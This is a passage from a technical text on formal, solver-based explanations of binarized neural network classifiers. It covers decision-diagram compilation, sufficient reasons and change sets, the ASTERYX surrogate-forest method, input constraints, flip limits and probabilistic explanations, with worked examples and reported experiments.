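| How many flips does an image need on average? | further joining, then counting | a separate search for every image |

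To test whether a set of pixels is sufficient, we follow the given value at each pixel in the set and both branches at every other pixel. The set is sufficient if no path reaches a different output. The deletion algorithm still needs one test per pixel, but none of the tests can turn into a long search.

We can find the fewest input flips that change the output in one pass from the bottom of the diagram to the top. Take the input A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, which has output 1. We label each node with the fewest flips needed to reach output 0 from there, so output 0 gets 0 and output 1 gets infinity. At each node above them, we compare the label of the child reached by keeping the input's value with one plus the label of the child reached by flipping it, and take the smaller. Nodes 4 and 3 get 1, and nodes 2 and 1 get 2, so changing the output takes two flips.

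To compute the average number of flips needed to change the label across all images, Shi and colleagues remove the images with a given label in layers. The first layer contains the images that lose the label after one flip. The second contains the images that one flip takes out of the remaining set, which need two flips to lose the label, and so on. In the example, three of the four inputs with output 1 are in the first layer and the fourth is in the second, so the average is 1.25. Removing each layer requires joining two diagrams for every pixel, so this calculation can take exponential time even after a successful compilation.

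Darwiche and Hirth use compiled classifiers to evaluate statements of the form "the decision would stay the same even if this changed, because of that". They apply their rule for "because" to the changed input. For example, the output for the four-pixel image 1100 would stay 1 even if x2 turned white, because x1 is black and x4 is white. These two pixel values are the only sufficient reason for the output on the changed image, 1000.

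### Three white pixels that make a zero

Shi and colleagues compiled networks that distinguish two digits in 16 × 16 images from the USPS collection, which show white digits on black. The networks have binary inputs and activations but real-valued weights, so they are not strictly BNNs. The researchers trained them with smooth activation functions, then replaced these with step functions.

The networks suit compilation because each neuron has few inputs. A first-layer neuron takes 3 × 3 pixels, and a second-layer neuron takes a 2 × 2 block of first-layer outputs. A second-layer neuron therefore depends on a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, which shares only one row or column with each neighbouring patch. The inputs were few enough for an exact compiler, so the researchers did not have to round the weights.

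A network that classifies images as 0 or 1, with 98.74% test accuracy, compiled into a sentential decision diagram (SDD) with 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. For one correctly classified 0, the smallest sufficient reason was three white pixels. For a 1, it was three black patches to the left and right and two white pixels in the centre.

Shi and colleagues then filled in the free pixels by hand. They kept the three white pixels of the 0 and drew a 1 around them, and the network still classified the image as a 0. They also turned the 1 into something that looks like a 0, which the network still classified as a 1. Other pairs of digits gave similar results. A three-pixel reason covers an eighth of all possible images, so it is easy to find a misleading image among them. These drawings don't measure how often the network fails on real handwriting, but they do show that its test for a 0 is much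 cruder than its accuracy suggests.

The diagram also showed that some pixels never affect the label. Many lie along the right and bottom edges, where the filters don't reach. Another block, closer to the middle, feeds only one filter in the second layer, and that filter's output never changes the label. Most of the other pixels can change the label in only one direction. For example, turning such a pixel white may change a "0" to a "1", but never a "1" to a "0".

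For ones and twos, the researchers trained two networks with the same design but different random starting values:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the SDD | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average flips needed, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Average flips needed, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Most flips needed by any image | 27 | 13 |

The accuracies differ by 1.25 percentage points, but averaged over all possible images, the first network needs more than three times as many pixel flips to change its output. On test images the ratio is only 1.7. Nearly all of the 2^256 possible images are visual noise, so the average over test images is a better guide to practical use. Computing that average doesn't require a diagram, because a solver can find the smallest number of flips for each test image separately. The figures that do require a diagram,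 such as the average over all images, are less informative about handwriting.

### Compiling true BNNs

*BDD4BNN* and its extended version, *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), compile networks with binary weights into OBDDs, one per label. The networks have dense layers, so each first-layer neuron takes every pixel as input. The table gives the 2023 version's results for MNIST digits reduced to a few pixels. The time limit was eight hours, and the diagrams cover every possible image.

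| Image | Neurons in hidden layers | Accuracy | Nodes | Time, sequential | Time, 39 parallel workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 25, 20 | 15% | 16,834 | 1.2 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 4 × 4 | 64, 32, 20 | 25% | 19,535 | 31 seconds | 1 second |
| 5 × 5 | 25, 25, 20 | 34% | 5.1 million | 7 minutes | 13 seconds |
| 6 × 6 | 15, 10 | 27% | 153 million | 3 hours | 1.8 minutes |
| 8 × 8 | 10 | 49% | – | timed out | timed out |

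None of the networks that were successfully compiled is a useful classifier, and the diagrams save less space than one might hope. There are 65,536 possible 4 × 4 binary images, so the first diagram has about a quarter as many nodes as a truth table has rows. The networks of Shi and colleagues have more pixels but much smaller diagrams, probably because each neuron depends on a small patch of the image. Those networks also have two labels instead of ten and were compiled into SDDs, either of which could also account for some of the difference.

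For larger images, Zhang and colleagues build a diagram only for a region around one image, such as all images that differ from it in at most r pixels. They work through the network layer by layer and keep only the combinations of neuron outputs that occur in the region. On two networks with 100 inputs, this pruning reduced the time to less than 40 seconds for r up to four, whereas every attempt without it ran out of time or memory.

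Their largest networks take full 28 × 28 images as input. One has four hidden layers of 50 neurons and 87% accuracy. With 39 workers, compiling its diagrams took an average of 38 seconds for up to four flips and 4.5 minutes for up to five. Another has a single hidden layer of 100 neurons and 85% accuracy. Compilation took 33 minutes for up to four flips and ran out of memory on one of the ten images. For up to five flips, it finished on only two of the ten. Wide layers seem to make compilation harder than additional layers do, as expected from the ceiling of one count per neuron.

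Building the diagram from clauses was much slower than building it directly from the neurons. Zhang and colleagues tried the clause method on 12 queries, and every attempt reached the eight-hour limit. The direct method took between 0.3 seconds and 30 minutes on the same queries.

### How far the explanation tests went

Sufficient reasons need a different kind of region, in which some pixels are free and the others are fixed. With 25 randomly chosen free pixels, compiling the two largest MNIST networks took 31 seconds and 2 minutes. Those 25 pixels have only 33.5 million settings, which the PiC-BNN chip could run through in a minute. The chip runs a different network, so the comparison is rough, but a diagram is hardly necessary for a region this small. A diagram is more useful for the region of up to four flips, which contains 15.7 billion images and would take the chip nearly eight hours.

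The explanation queries on the network with four hidden layers were also modest, since Zhang and colleagues left only the 28 pixels of the top row free. They looked for minimal sets of values in that row that guarantee a label. For an image of a 0, the set was empty, because no change to the top row affected the label. For an image of a 1, they found values that force the wrong label "4". The top row of an MNIST image is normally blank, so we learn little from these results about how the network recognizes digits. Sufficient reasons for the conventional networks described earlier typically fix about 500 pixels, which leaves more than 280 free, compared with 28 here.

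They also computed "essential features", which are the pixel values shared by all images in a region that receive a certain label. For example, they found the pixels on which all images within four flips of an 8 that the network labels "4" agree. Having these pixel values is necessary for the error but not sufficient.

The benefit was clearer for counting. Zhang and colleagues ran 360 tests on four networks, counting the ways to flip up to four pixels that alter the label, and got an exact count in every test. The approximate counter from *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* solved 294. On those tests, the parallel version of the diagram method was on average 106 to 684 times faster, depending on the network and the number of flips.

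The approximate counts were nevertheless accurate, with errors of at most 20%. The 2021 version of *BDD4BNN* had reported that 26 of 115 counts fell outside the permitted factor of 1.8. In that version, the BDD4BNN program counted a change as an error if the new label differed from the correct digit, while the approximate counter compared the new label with the network's original prediction. The two programs therefore counted different things for images that the network misclassified, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

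### When one compilation pays for itself

Compilation saves time overall when the same diagram can be used to answer enough questions to offset the time spent building it. Bertossi and León (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, measured this for SHAP scores. Their BNN has 13 yes-or-no inputs and one hidden layer of 13 neurons, and it predicts whether house prices in a Californian neighbourhood are above average. They converted the network into clauses without auxiliary variables, then into an SDD, and finally into a circuit of 18,671 nodes.

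The conversion took 1.3 hours, nearly all of it on the clauses. Computing exact scores for 100 neighbourhoods then took 4.2 minutes, compared with 7.7 hours using the SHAP formula on the network directly. At these speeds, converting the network first saves time overall after about 18 neighbourhoods.

The direct method is a weak baseline, though. Thirteen inputs have only 8,192 combinations, so a complete truth table has fewer rows than the circuit has nodes. With that table in memory, computing all the averages in the SHAP formula takes about 1.6 million additions per neighbourhood, which well-written code can do in under a second. The experiment shows that the circuit method works, but not that it is worth using on a network this small. Even exact SHAP scores can mislead, as in the three-feature example at the start.

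A truth table would be impossible for larger networks, but the conversion would also be harder. The time needed to build an SDD from clauses grows exponentially only with the treewidth, which measures how far the links between variables are from forming a tree. Treewidth is highest when all the variables are linked to one another, in which case it is one less than the number of variables. Bertossi and León's formula has 13 variables and a treewidth of 12, so the theory does not guarantee any saving for it. Dense layers tend to produce such formulas because every neuron receives every input.

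Compiling a diagram for a region saves time less often, because the diagram covers only one image and its surroundings. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, counting the label changes took less than five seconds on average once the diagram existed, even where building it had taken 20 minutes. More questions about the same region would take almost no extra time, but the next image needs a new diagram. A user who wants one explanation for each of a thousand digits would have to compile a thousand diagrams. Yang and colleagues' solver can answer many robustness and counting queries without building a diagram.

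## Explaining a simpler model fitted around one image

Some networks are too large for a solver to handle as formulas or to compile into diagrams. *ASTERYX* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, 2021) proposes explaining a simpler classifier instead. The program collects images near the one in question, runs the network on them and fits the simpler classifier to the network's outputs. It then translates this surrogate into clauses and uses standard SAT tools to list the surrogate's sufficient reasons and minimal change sets. The program needs only the network's outputs, so it can also explain a classifier whose weights are secret.

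LIME also fits a simple model around one input, but it only takes scores from that model. ASTERYX uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the label, because a forest can approximate the network closely and still have a compact formula. *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024) also computes formal explanations for a random forest used as a substitute for another model.

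### From trees to clauses

The worked example in ASTERYX is a conventional neural network that guesses a US Congressman's party from 16 votes. A surrogate with three trees agreed with it on 91.7% of the neighbouring inputs. Write 1 for a yes vote and for the label "Republican", and 0 for a no vote and for "Democrat". The first tree tests up to three votes:

- If X5 is 0, it outputs 0.
- If X5 is 1 and X15 is 0, it outputs 1.
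- If X5 and X15 are both 1, it outputs the value of X4.

Two paths through this tree end in 0. One requires X5 = 0, and the other requires X5 = 1, X15 = 1 and X4 = 0. The tree outputs 1 exactly when the input follows neither path, so we negate each path and join the results with "and":

y1 ⇔ X5 ∧ (¬X5 ∨ ¬X15 ∨ X4)

The other two trees become

y2 ⇔ X4 ∧ (¬X4 ∨ ¬X11 ∨ X16)

y3 ⇔ (X9 ∨ X14) ∧ (X9 ∨ ¬X14 ∨ X5) ∧ (¬X9 ∨ X12) ∧ (¬X9 ∨ ¬X12 ∨ ¬X11)

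ASTERYX turns these equivalences into clauses with the Tseitin transformation, which adds an auxiliary variable for each part of a formula and keeps the size of the result proportional to the formula's length. We could also write one clause per leaf, without auxiliary variables. For example, the clause for the leaf in the second bullet point is ¬X5 ∨ X15 ∨ y1.

The majority vote is a reified cardinality constraint, the same kind of statement as a neuron in a BNN:

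y ⇔ (y1 + y2 + y3 ≥ 2)

The member in the example voted no on X4, X5 and X12 and yes on X9, and all three trees output 0. The forest's decision has three sufficient reasons, {X4, X5}, {X5, X12} and {X4, X9, X12}. The second is sufficient because X5 = 0 makes the first tree output 0, and X5 = 0 and X12 = 0 together make the third tree output 0 regardless of X9. The four minimal change sets are {X4, X5}, {X4, X12}, {X5, X9} and {X5, X12}.

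For an even number of trees, the formula also has to handle ties the way the forest does. Boumazouza and colleagues set the threshold at half the trees, so five votes out of ten are enough for output 1. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a separate encoding, based on pseudo-Boolean constraints, for forests that average the trees' confidence instead of counting votes.

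### Ten trees for each image

Boumazouza and colleagues tested the method on BNNs that each distinguish one MNIST digit from the others. For each image, they fitted a forest of ten trees, up to 24 levels deep, to about 200 neighbours that differed from it in at most 250 pixels. They used 1,000 to 1,500 images per network and stopped each enumeration after 600 seconds. Their 2022 paper repeats the same figures, so the two papers contain only one MNIST experiment.

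| Digit | Average agreement | Average variables | Average clauses | Average change sets | Most change sets | Average time (s) | Longest time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1,979 | 5,540 | 35,790 | 285,219 | 21 | 234 |
| 2 | 93% | 2,172 | 6,050 | 63,916 | 546,005 | 42 | 600 |
| 5 | 99% | 2,481 | 6,856 | 99,174 | 633,416 | 78 | 600 |
| 6 | 96% | 2,270 | 6,293 | 79,520 | 640,868 | 51 | 531 |
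| 8 | 95% | 2,059 | 5,727 | 4,846 | 65,554 | 2 | 35 |

The formulas have several hundred times fewer variables than the exact BNN formulas of 2018, and building one took about a second. For the digits 2 and 5, some runs reached the time limit, so the true averages are probably higher than the table shows.

The agreement figures are less impressive than they look. A black-and-white MNIST digit has only about 100 ink pixels, so two digits rarely differ in more than 250, and this radius excludes few real digits. If the neighbours are a fair sample of MNIST, about one in ten is a 2. A forest that always answered "not a 2" would then agree with the network about 90% of the time, compared with the 93% in the table. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes agreement within a neighbourhood as a common test for local surrogates, and mentions calculating it separately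 for each label when the labels are unbalanced, which would have helped here. Boumazouza and colleagues don't state whether they measured agreement on neighbours held back from training, which matters because ten deep trees can nearly memorize 200 images.

The table covers only change sets. Boumazouza and colleagues write that the numbers of sufficient reasons are of the same order of magnitude, but they give no figures. The duality between the two kinds of explanation doesn't imply that their numbers are similar. For example, thirty change sets of two pixels each, with no pixel in common, would produce 2^30 sufficient reasons, more than a billion.

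They suggest computing the reasons as minimal hitting sets of the change sets. This works only if the list of change sets is complete. For the four-pixel image 1100, suppose the search stops after finding {x1} and {x2, x4}. The set {x1, x2} hits both, but it isn't sufficient, because the image 1111 has the same values for x1 and x2 and its output is 0. A run that reaches the time limit can therefore produce reasons that aren't sufficient even for the forest.

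### What the proofs are about

Boumazouza and colleagues describe the results as formal explanations, but the solver proves them only for the forest. Their theorems equate sufficient reasons with minimal unsatisfiable subsets for whichever classifier the clauses describe. They call the clauses "almost equivalent" to the network, so a proof about the forest may not hold for the network.

The four-pixel network shows how this can happen even with perfect agreement. The network outputs 1 for 1100 and for three of the four images that differ from it in one pixel, and 0 for the fourth, 0100. A tree that tests only x1 therefore agrees with the network on all five images. For this tree, {x1} is a sufficient reason, and a solver would prove it. But {x1} isn't sufficient for the network, which outputs 0 for 1001 and 1111. The tree's only minimal change set is also {x1}, which is correct for the network,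 but the tree misses {x2, x4} and {x3, x4}.

The gap is much wider for MNIST. If five votes out of ten are enough for output 1, output 0 means that at least six trees voted 0. Fixing every pixel that six of these trees tested keeps the forest's answer the same, and there are at most 6 × 24 = 144 such pixels. The other 640 or more can take any value, so the claim covers at least 2^640 images, or more than 10^192, while the forest learned from about 200.

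The test of Anchor on BNNs, mentioned at the start, shows that sampling can overestimate a rule's accuracy. Narodytska and colleagues computed Anchor's rules for 300 inputs from each of three tabular datasets. Anchor estimated that its rules were right over 99% of the time on average, but counting solutions of the exact formula gave accuracies that were 13, 25 and 34 percentage points lower on average for the three datasets. When they counted only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the remaining features, the average gaps were still 8, 21 and 20 points. Part of the gap arises because Anchor samples inputs that resemble the data, while the count weights every input equally. The count is the more relevant test, though, because a sufficient reason has to hold for all inputs. Anchor doesn't fit a forest, so these gaps don't measure how often ASTERYX is wrong, but both methods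 generalize from a sample.

One alternative is to guarantee an explanation only for the sampled inputs. *The Explanation Game* uses such explanations for models that are too large for exact reasoning. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, note that checking one takes time proportional to the number of samples times the number of features, whatever the classifier. ASTERYX doesn't guarantee that its explanations hold even for the sampled inputs, because with 95% agreement between the forest and the original model, a reason proved for the forest can fail on one of the sampled neighbours.

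Amgoud and colleagues also prove that no sample-based method can guarantee all three of these properties together: it always returns an explanation, every explanation is minimal on the sample, and explanations of different labels never contradict each other. Two such explanations contradict each other when some input fits both. In the four-pixel example, 1001 fits both the tree's reason {x1} for output 1 and a genuine reason for output 0, which fixes x2 and x3 as white and x4 as black. ASTERYX fits a new forest for every image, so nothing prevents its explanations from contradicting each other in this way.

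### Checking the answers on the network

A change set is easy to check by flipping its pixels and running the network once. The PiC-BNN chip could test all 99,174 change sets for an average image of the "5" network in a fifth of a second. Boumazouza and colleagues show individual examples but don't report how many of the forest's change sets also change the network's label, which would be the most useful figure for judging the method.

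A set of pixel flips that passes may still contain unnecessary ones, since it is minimal only for the forest. For a set of ten pixels, running the network on the 1,022 smaller combinations shows whether any of the flips are unnecessary, but larger sets need a solver.

Proving a sufficient reason takes one "unsatisfiable" answer on the network's exact formula, and Yang and colleagues' solver can certify that answer. Boumazouza and colleagues list BNNs among the classifiers that can be encoded directly, so this check was possible in principle, but they treated the networks as black boxes.

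*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* gives a method for repairing a failed reason, and tests it on boosted trees. The method starts from the whole input and runs the deletion algorithm, trying to remove features outside the proposed reason first so that those inside it are more likely to be kept. For the proposed reason {x1} on input 1100, the algorithm removes x2 and x3, then keeps x4 and x1, which gives the genuine reason {x1, x4}.

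In one of the paper's examples, a classifier labels a pit viper "reptile", and Anchor attributes this to the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad fits all four conditions but gets the label "amphibian". The repaired explanation has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Across five datasets, checking an explanation took 0.05 to 1.33 seconds on average, and repairing one took 0.12 to 8.26 seconds.

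If the proposed reason passes, the deletion algorithm only has to try removing the pixels inside it. It can usually remove some. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) reports that, in tests that included BNNs, the vast majority of the correct explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchor were not minimal.

The surrogate therefore saves the most work when its reason is correct. A wrong reason can take 785 solver calls for an MNIST image, one more than deletion without a surrogate. If the solver can't complete even one call on the exact formula, the surrogate's reason remains a guess, although its change sets are still easy to test.

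### Ranking thousands of explanations

Nobody can read 99,174 change sets. ASTERYX therefore scores each explanation in three ways:

- Parsimony is 1 divided by the number of pixels, so shorter explanations score higher.
- Generality is the share of neighbours that have the same label and the same explanation.
- Responsibility is 1 divided by the number of explanations the image has.

The responsibility score is the same for every explanation of an image, so it can't rank them. A variant gives each explanation its highest score on any neighbour that shares it. Parsimony is more useful, but a MaxSAT solver can find a smallest change set without listing the others.

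Generality resembles "coverage", the term Cooper and Amgoud (2024) use in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* for the set of inputs that an explanation accounts for. They show that ignoring constraints between features can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations, and they use coverage to discard them.

ASTERYX also combines the explanations into scores for individual pixels, which it can display as a heat map. A pixel's involvement is the share of explanations that contain it. Its responsibility is 1 divided by the average size of those explanations. The exact explanations of 1100 give these scores:

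| Score | x1 | x4 | x2 and x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involvement in sufficient reasons | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Involvement in change sets | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Responsibility, from sufficient reasons | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Responsibility, from change sets | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Two of the four scores rank x4 above x1, although x1 is the only pixel that belongs to every sufficient reason and the only one that changes the output by itself. In the third row, x1 ranks lower because the score uses average size and x1 also belongs to the larger reason. A heat map should be labeled with the score it shows and the kind of explanation that score comes from.

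In *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023) study three ways to compute such scores from sufficient reasons, and prove that each is the only one that satisfies its own list of properties. The first counts the reasons that contain a feature, which gives the same ranking as involvement. The second adds up 1/size over those reasons, which gives x1 a score of 0.83, x4 0.50 and the other two 0.33. The third uses only the smallest reason that contains the feature, so x1 and x4 tie at 0.50. All three give zero to a feature that appears in no reason, which SHAP does not always do.

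Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, use the same formula as involvement in sufficient reasons, but compute it from the exact formula of the classifier. For boosted trees on MNIST, they could list every reason only after shrinking the images to 10 × 10 pixels, but partial lists were already useful. On the task of telling 1 from 3, their total error over the 100 pixels was 5.7 after ten seconds and 2.7 after 20 minutes, compared with 10.1 for SHAP and 11.5 for LIME. These errors are measured against the exact involvement scores, which SHAP and LIME don't try to compute. To get many reasons early, the program searches for change sets and collects reasons as a by-product.

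Boumazouza and colleagues compared the pixels with the highest involvement scores with those SHAP ranked highest on about 100 images, and found that they coincided in 20% to 46% of cases. They consider their heat maps simpler and easier to understand, but didn't test this with users. The disagreement doesn't show which method is closer to the network, because ASTERYX calculates its scores from the forest. In the four-pixel example, the one-test tree would give x1 an involvement of 1 and every other pixel 0, hiding the role of x4. Testing every change set on the network before calculating the scores, and discarding those that fail, would remove false entries but wouldn't recover the explanations that the forest missed.

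## What the proofs say about real images

A sufficient reason must hold for every setting of the free pixels, and almost none of these settings look like a real image. If a reason fixes 500 pixels of an MNIST digit and we colour the other 284 at random, about 142 of them turn black, although a whole handwritten digit has only about 100 black pixels. The deletion algorithm removes a pixel from the reason only if every image that matches the remaining pixels still gets the same label, so one meaningless image is enough to keep a pixel in. The reason may then be longer than a user needs, or include pixels with no visible meaning. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* raises this objection to formal explanations in general, and Bassan and colleagues describe it as common.

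The four-pixel camera in the earlier example only produces images with exactly two black pixels. With this camera, {x1, x2} is enough to explain the network's output for 1100, because the image 1111, which made the deletion algorithm keep x3, cannot occur.

The length of the reasons depends on the network. The conventional networks of 2018 needed about 500 pixels per digit, but one of the compiled networks needed only three white pixels to recognize a 0. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) computed reasons for seven BNNs that each tell two MNIST digits apart, such as 0 and 8. The averages were between 19 and 30 pixels.

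Defenders of formal explanations can reply that the guarantee also covers real images. They can add that strange images show what the network computes. The three-pixel reason was informative because someone could draw a 1 around those pixels and still get the label "0", which a test on ordinary handwriting might never have shown. Deployed networks also receive unexpected inputs from dirty scanners or attackers.

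The reply is right for an auditor who wants to know what the network could do with any input, but the objection is right for a user who asks why the network read this scan as a 3. A pixel that is necessary only because of noise images explains little about scans. The user can partly check for such pixels, because the deletion algorithm has found an image with a different label for every pixel it keeps. If that image looks like a digit, the pixel matters in practice. If it looks like noise, the user still doesn't know whether the pixel matters, because the solver returns any counterexample, not necessarily the most realistic one.

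While unrealistic images can make a sufficient reason too long, they can make a counterfactual's change set too short. For example, flipping three scattered pixels may change the label without producing anything a person could have written.

### Ruling out impossible inputs

The most direct remedy is to describe the possible inputs with a constraint and ignore all others. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, treat the classifier as undefined on inputs that violate the constraint. A set S is then sufficient when

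for every image x that satisfies the constraint: if xi = vi for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

In the solver's test, we add the constraint to the hard clauses so that any counterexample the solver returns is a possible image. Gorji and Rubin show that we have to explain the statement "if the input is possible, the output is 1", not "the input is possible and the output is 1". For the two-black-pixel camera and the image 1100, the reason for the "and" version would have to include all four pixels, because freeing any one allows an impossible image, with one or three black pixels.

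Every ordinary sufficient reason contains a sufficient reason under the constraint, so a constraint can shorten the smallest reasons but never lengthen them. *Eliminating The Impossible* proves that, conversely, every change set under the constraint contains an ordinary one. Its experiments included BNNs trained on tabular personal data. The table gives the average size of the smallest explanations, in features.

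| Dataset | Features | Reason, before | Reason, after | Change set, before | Change set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 65 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| compas (reoffending) | 16 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| lending (loans) | 35 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The constraints were if-then rules that a MaxSAT-based program had learned from the training data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". These rules also made sufficient reasons faster to compute.

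We lose the guarantee for any input that breaks a rule. The learned rules were about 99% accurate on new data, but each dataset had about 2,000 of them, so a real person's data could easily break one. The researchers therefore also compute a minimal set of rules on which a given explanation depends, so that a user who doubts one of those rules knows the explanation is in doubt too.

Constraints can also produce misleading reasons. Cooper and Amgoud give an example in which the classifier reads only the first of two features and outputs 1 when that feature is 0. If the first feature is 0 whenever the second is, then "the second feature is 0" is a sufficient reason, although the classifier ignores the second feature. Similarly, for our camera, {x3, x4} is a sufficient reason for 1100 because a white bottom row forces the top row to be black, yet the set leaves out x1, which must be 1 for the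 output to be 1.

Cooper and Amgoud prefer explanations that cover more possible inputs. If every image has exactly two black pixels, {x1, x4} covers 1100 and 1010, while {x1, x2} and {x3, x4} each cover only 1100, so only {x1, x4} remains. They show that finding such an explanation is computationally much harder than finding an ordinary one.

For images, the approach mostly fails at the first step. Narodytska and colleagues remark that it may be impossible to describe the valid inputs of an image dataset with a formula. Simple facts are easy to add. For example, adding the fact that the top row of an MNIST image is blank removes that row from every reason. A more ambitious option would be to train a second BNN to separate digits from noise and add its clauses to the formula. The proof would then cover every input the second network accepts, including any noise it mistakes for a digit.

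### Limiting the number of flips

We can also restrict the proof to images close to the original. The survey *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* (Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues) calls the result a distance-restricted explanation. For black-and-white images, the usual distance is the number of flipped pixels. A set S of pixels is then sufficient if every image that keeps S and flips at most r other pixels gets the same label as the original. The formula needs one more cardinality constraint, which limits the number of flips to r.

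If at most r pixels can change, a sufficient set only needs to share a pixel with each minimal change set of at most r pixels, because of the duality between reasons and change sets. The image 1100 has the minimal change sets {x1}, {x2, x4} and {x3, x4}. For r = 1, only {x1} counts, so {x1} is the sufficient reason. For r = 2, all three count, so the sufficient reasons are {x1, x4} and {x1, x2, x3}, as they are without a limit.

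If the flip limit r is smaller than the size of the smallest change set, the empty set is sufficient. For an image that needs seven flips to change its classification, every limit up to six gives an explanation with no pixels in it. This is a useful robustness result, but it doesn't explain the classification.

The guarantee covers only images within r flips of the original, and the limit doesn't make those images realistic. The images within ten flips of a handwritten 3 are mostly the same 3 with specks on it. Another person's 3 usually differs in far more than ten pixels, so the proof doesn't cover it. A flip limit therefore suits questions about damage to one particular image but does little to answer the objection about handwriting. It does make the queries much easier, as the running times for conventional networks showed.

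### Slicing the input domain

Slicing splits one large query into several smaller ones. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) applies it to ReLU networks with real-valued inputs. The method cuts a feature's range in half and simplifies the network separately for each half, since a neuron that varies over the whole range may be constant over part of it. A feature is unnecessary only if the label cannot change in any slice.

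For a black-and-white pixel, the two slices are "black" and "white". To test whether {x1, x4} is sufficient for the image 1100, we can slice on x2. If x2 is black, h1 and h3 always fire, so the output is 1 and no search is needed. If x2 is white, h2 always fires, and either h1 or h3 also fires, depending on x3. Both slices give output 1, so {x1, x4} is sufficient.

Queiroz and colleagues check every slice, which preserves both the proof of sufficiency and the proof that no feature is redundant. If we checked only the slice in which x2 is black, the proof would hold only there. With up to three slices, the time per explanation fell by around 40% for some of the deeper networks, but on small ones the overhead often exceeded the time saved. BNNs may benefit less, because a SAT solver already splits the problem this way whenever it tries a colour for a pixel.

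### Sufficient with a stated probability

Another way to shorten explanations is to tolerate exceptions. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, fix a threshold and call a set of pixels relevant if the label stays the same with at least that probability when the other pixels are random. Each free pixel is black or white with equal probability, independently of the rest. For a threshold T, the condition is

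(number of images that agree with v on S and get v's label) / (number of images that agree with v on S) ≥ T

The formula for the network stays the same, but a program now has to count or estimate the counterexamples, rather than only decide whether one exists. Deciding whether some set of at most k pixels reaches the threshold is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems that would be in NP if a computer could instantly tell whether most assignments satisfy a formula. Wäldchen and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set whose size is reasonably close to the smallest.

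As an earlier example showed, a set that reaches the threshold may fall below it when we add pixels, so one pass of the deletion algorithm no longer guarantees a minimal set. Repeating the pass doesn't always produce one either. For example, suppose a classifier of three-pixel images outputs 0 when exactly two pixels are black and 1 otherwise, and we want to explain the all-black image with a threshold of 60%.

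| Pixels fixed as black | Share of images with output 1 |
|---|---|
| all three | 100% |
| any two | 50% |
| any one | 50% |
| none | 62.5% |

The algorithm starts from all three pixels and cannot remove any, because removing any one lowers the share to 50%. It stops there on every run, even though the empty set passes. Izza and colleagues call such a result locally minimal, meaning that no single pixel can be dropped, though a larger group might be. In earlier tests on decision trees, almost all locally minimal explanations were truly minimal, so the loss may be small in practice.

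For their seven MNIST networks, Izza and colleagues started from an ordinary sufficient reason and kept removing pixels as long as an approximate counter estimated that at least 99% of images matching the remaining pixels would get the same prediction. This shortened the explanations from 19–30 pixels to 9–13. An ordinary reason took about half a second on average to compute, while the shorter ones, which carry a weaker guarantee, took between 28 and 345 seconds. On the network for 0 and 8, 11 of 100 runs timed out.

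Random sampling is cheaper. To estimate a share to within ε, except with probability δ, it is enough to run the network on

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random fillings. Suppose we want all 784 tests of a deletion pass to be accurate to one percentage point, with 95% confidence overall. Each test then needs about 52,000 fillings. The PiC-BNN chip could complete the whole pass in a little over a minute. The result has statistical support in place of a proof.

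The more serious problem with a 99% guarantee is that it counts all fillings equally, and nearly all fillings are noise. Every handwritten digit that contains the fixed pixels could be in the remaining 1%. An ordinary sufficient reason covers every filling, including those digits, so allowing exceptions may give up the guarantee on the images that matter most to users.

Bassan and colleagues also consider taking probabilities from a dataset instead of from random pixels. The weakness is that few images in a dataset agree on many pixels. If the original is the only image that matches the fixed pixels, the share is automatically 100%.

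### Measuring Anchor's rules

Narodytska and colleagues also counted solutions when they checked Anchor's rules in 2019. In one of their examples, Anchor explains a predicted income above $50,000 with the rule "white and male". A rule's precision is the share of matching inputs that get the same prediction.

For a BNN, we can write the precision as a ratio of two counts. Narodytska and colleagues joined three formulas with "and": one for the network, one for the rule and one for the inputs they wanted to consider. They counted the solutions with the predicted label and divided by the total number of solutions. The networks had three hidden blocks and about 25 neurons per layer, and the formulas had between 21,000 and 75,000 variables.

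The researchers set Anchor to find rules with a precision of at least 95%, and the precision it reported averaged more than 99%. The table shows the gaps mentioned earlier for each dataset, first over all matching inputs, then over those that differ from the original in at most half of the remaining features.

| Dataset | Predicts | Network's accuracy | Gap, all inputs | Gap, nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
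| lending | whether a loan is granted | 83% | 13 points | 8 points |
| recidivism | whether a released prisoner reoffends | 63% | 25 points | 21 points |
| adult | whether income exceeds $50,000 | 82% | 34 points | 20 points |

On the income data, a rule that supposedly held 99% of the time therefore held about 65% of the time on average.

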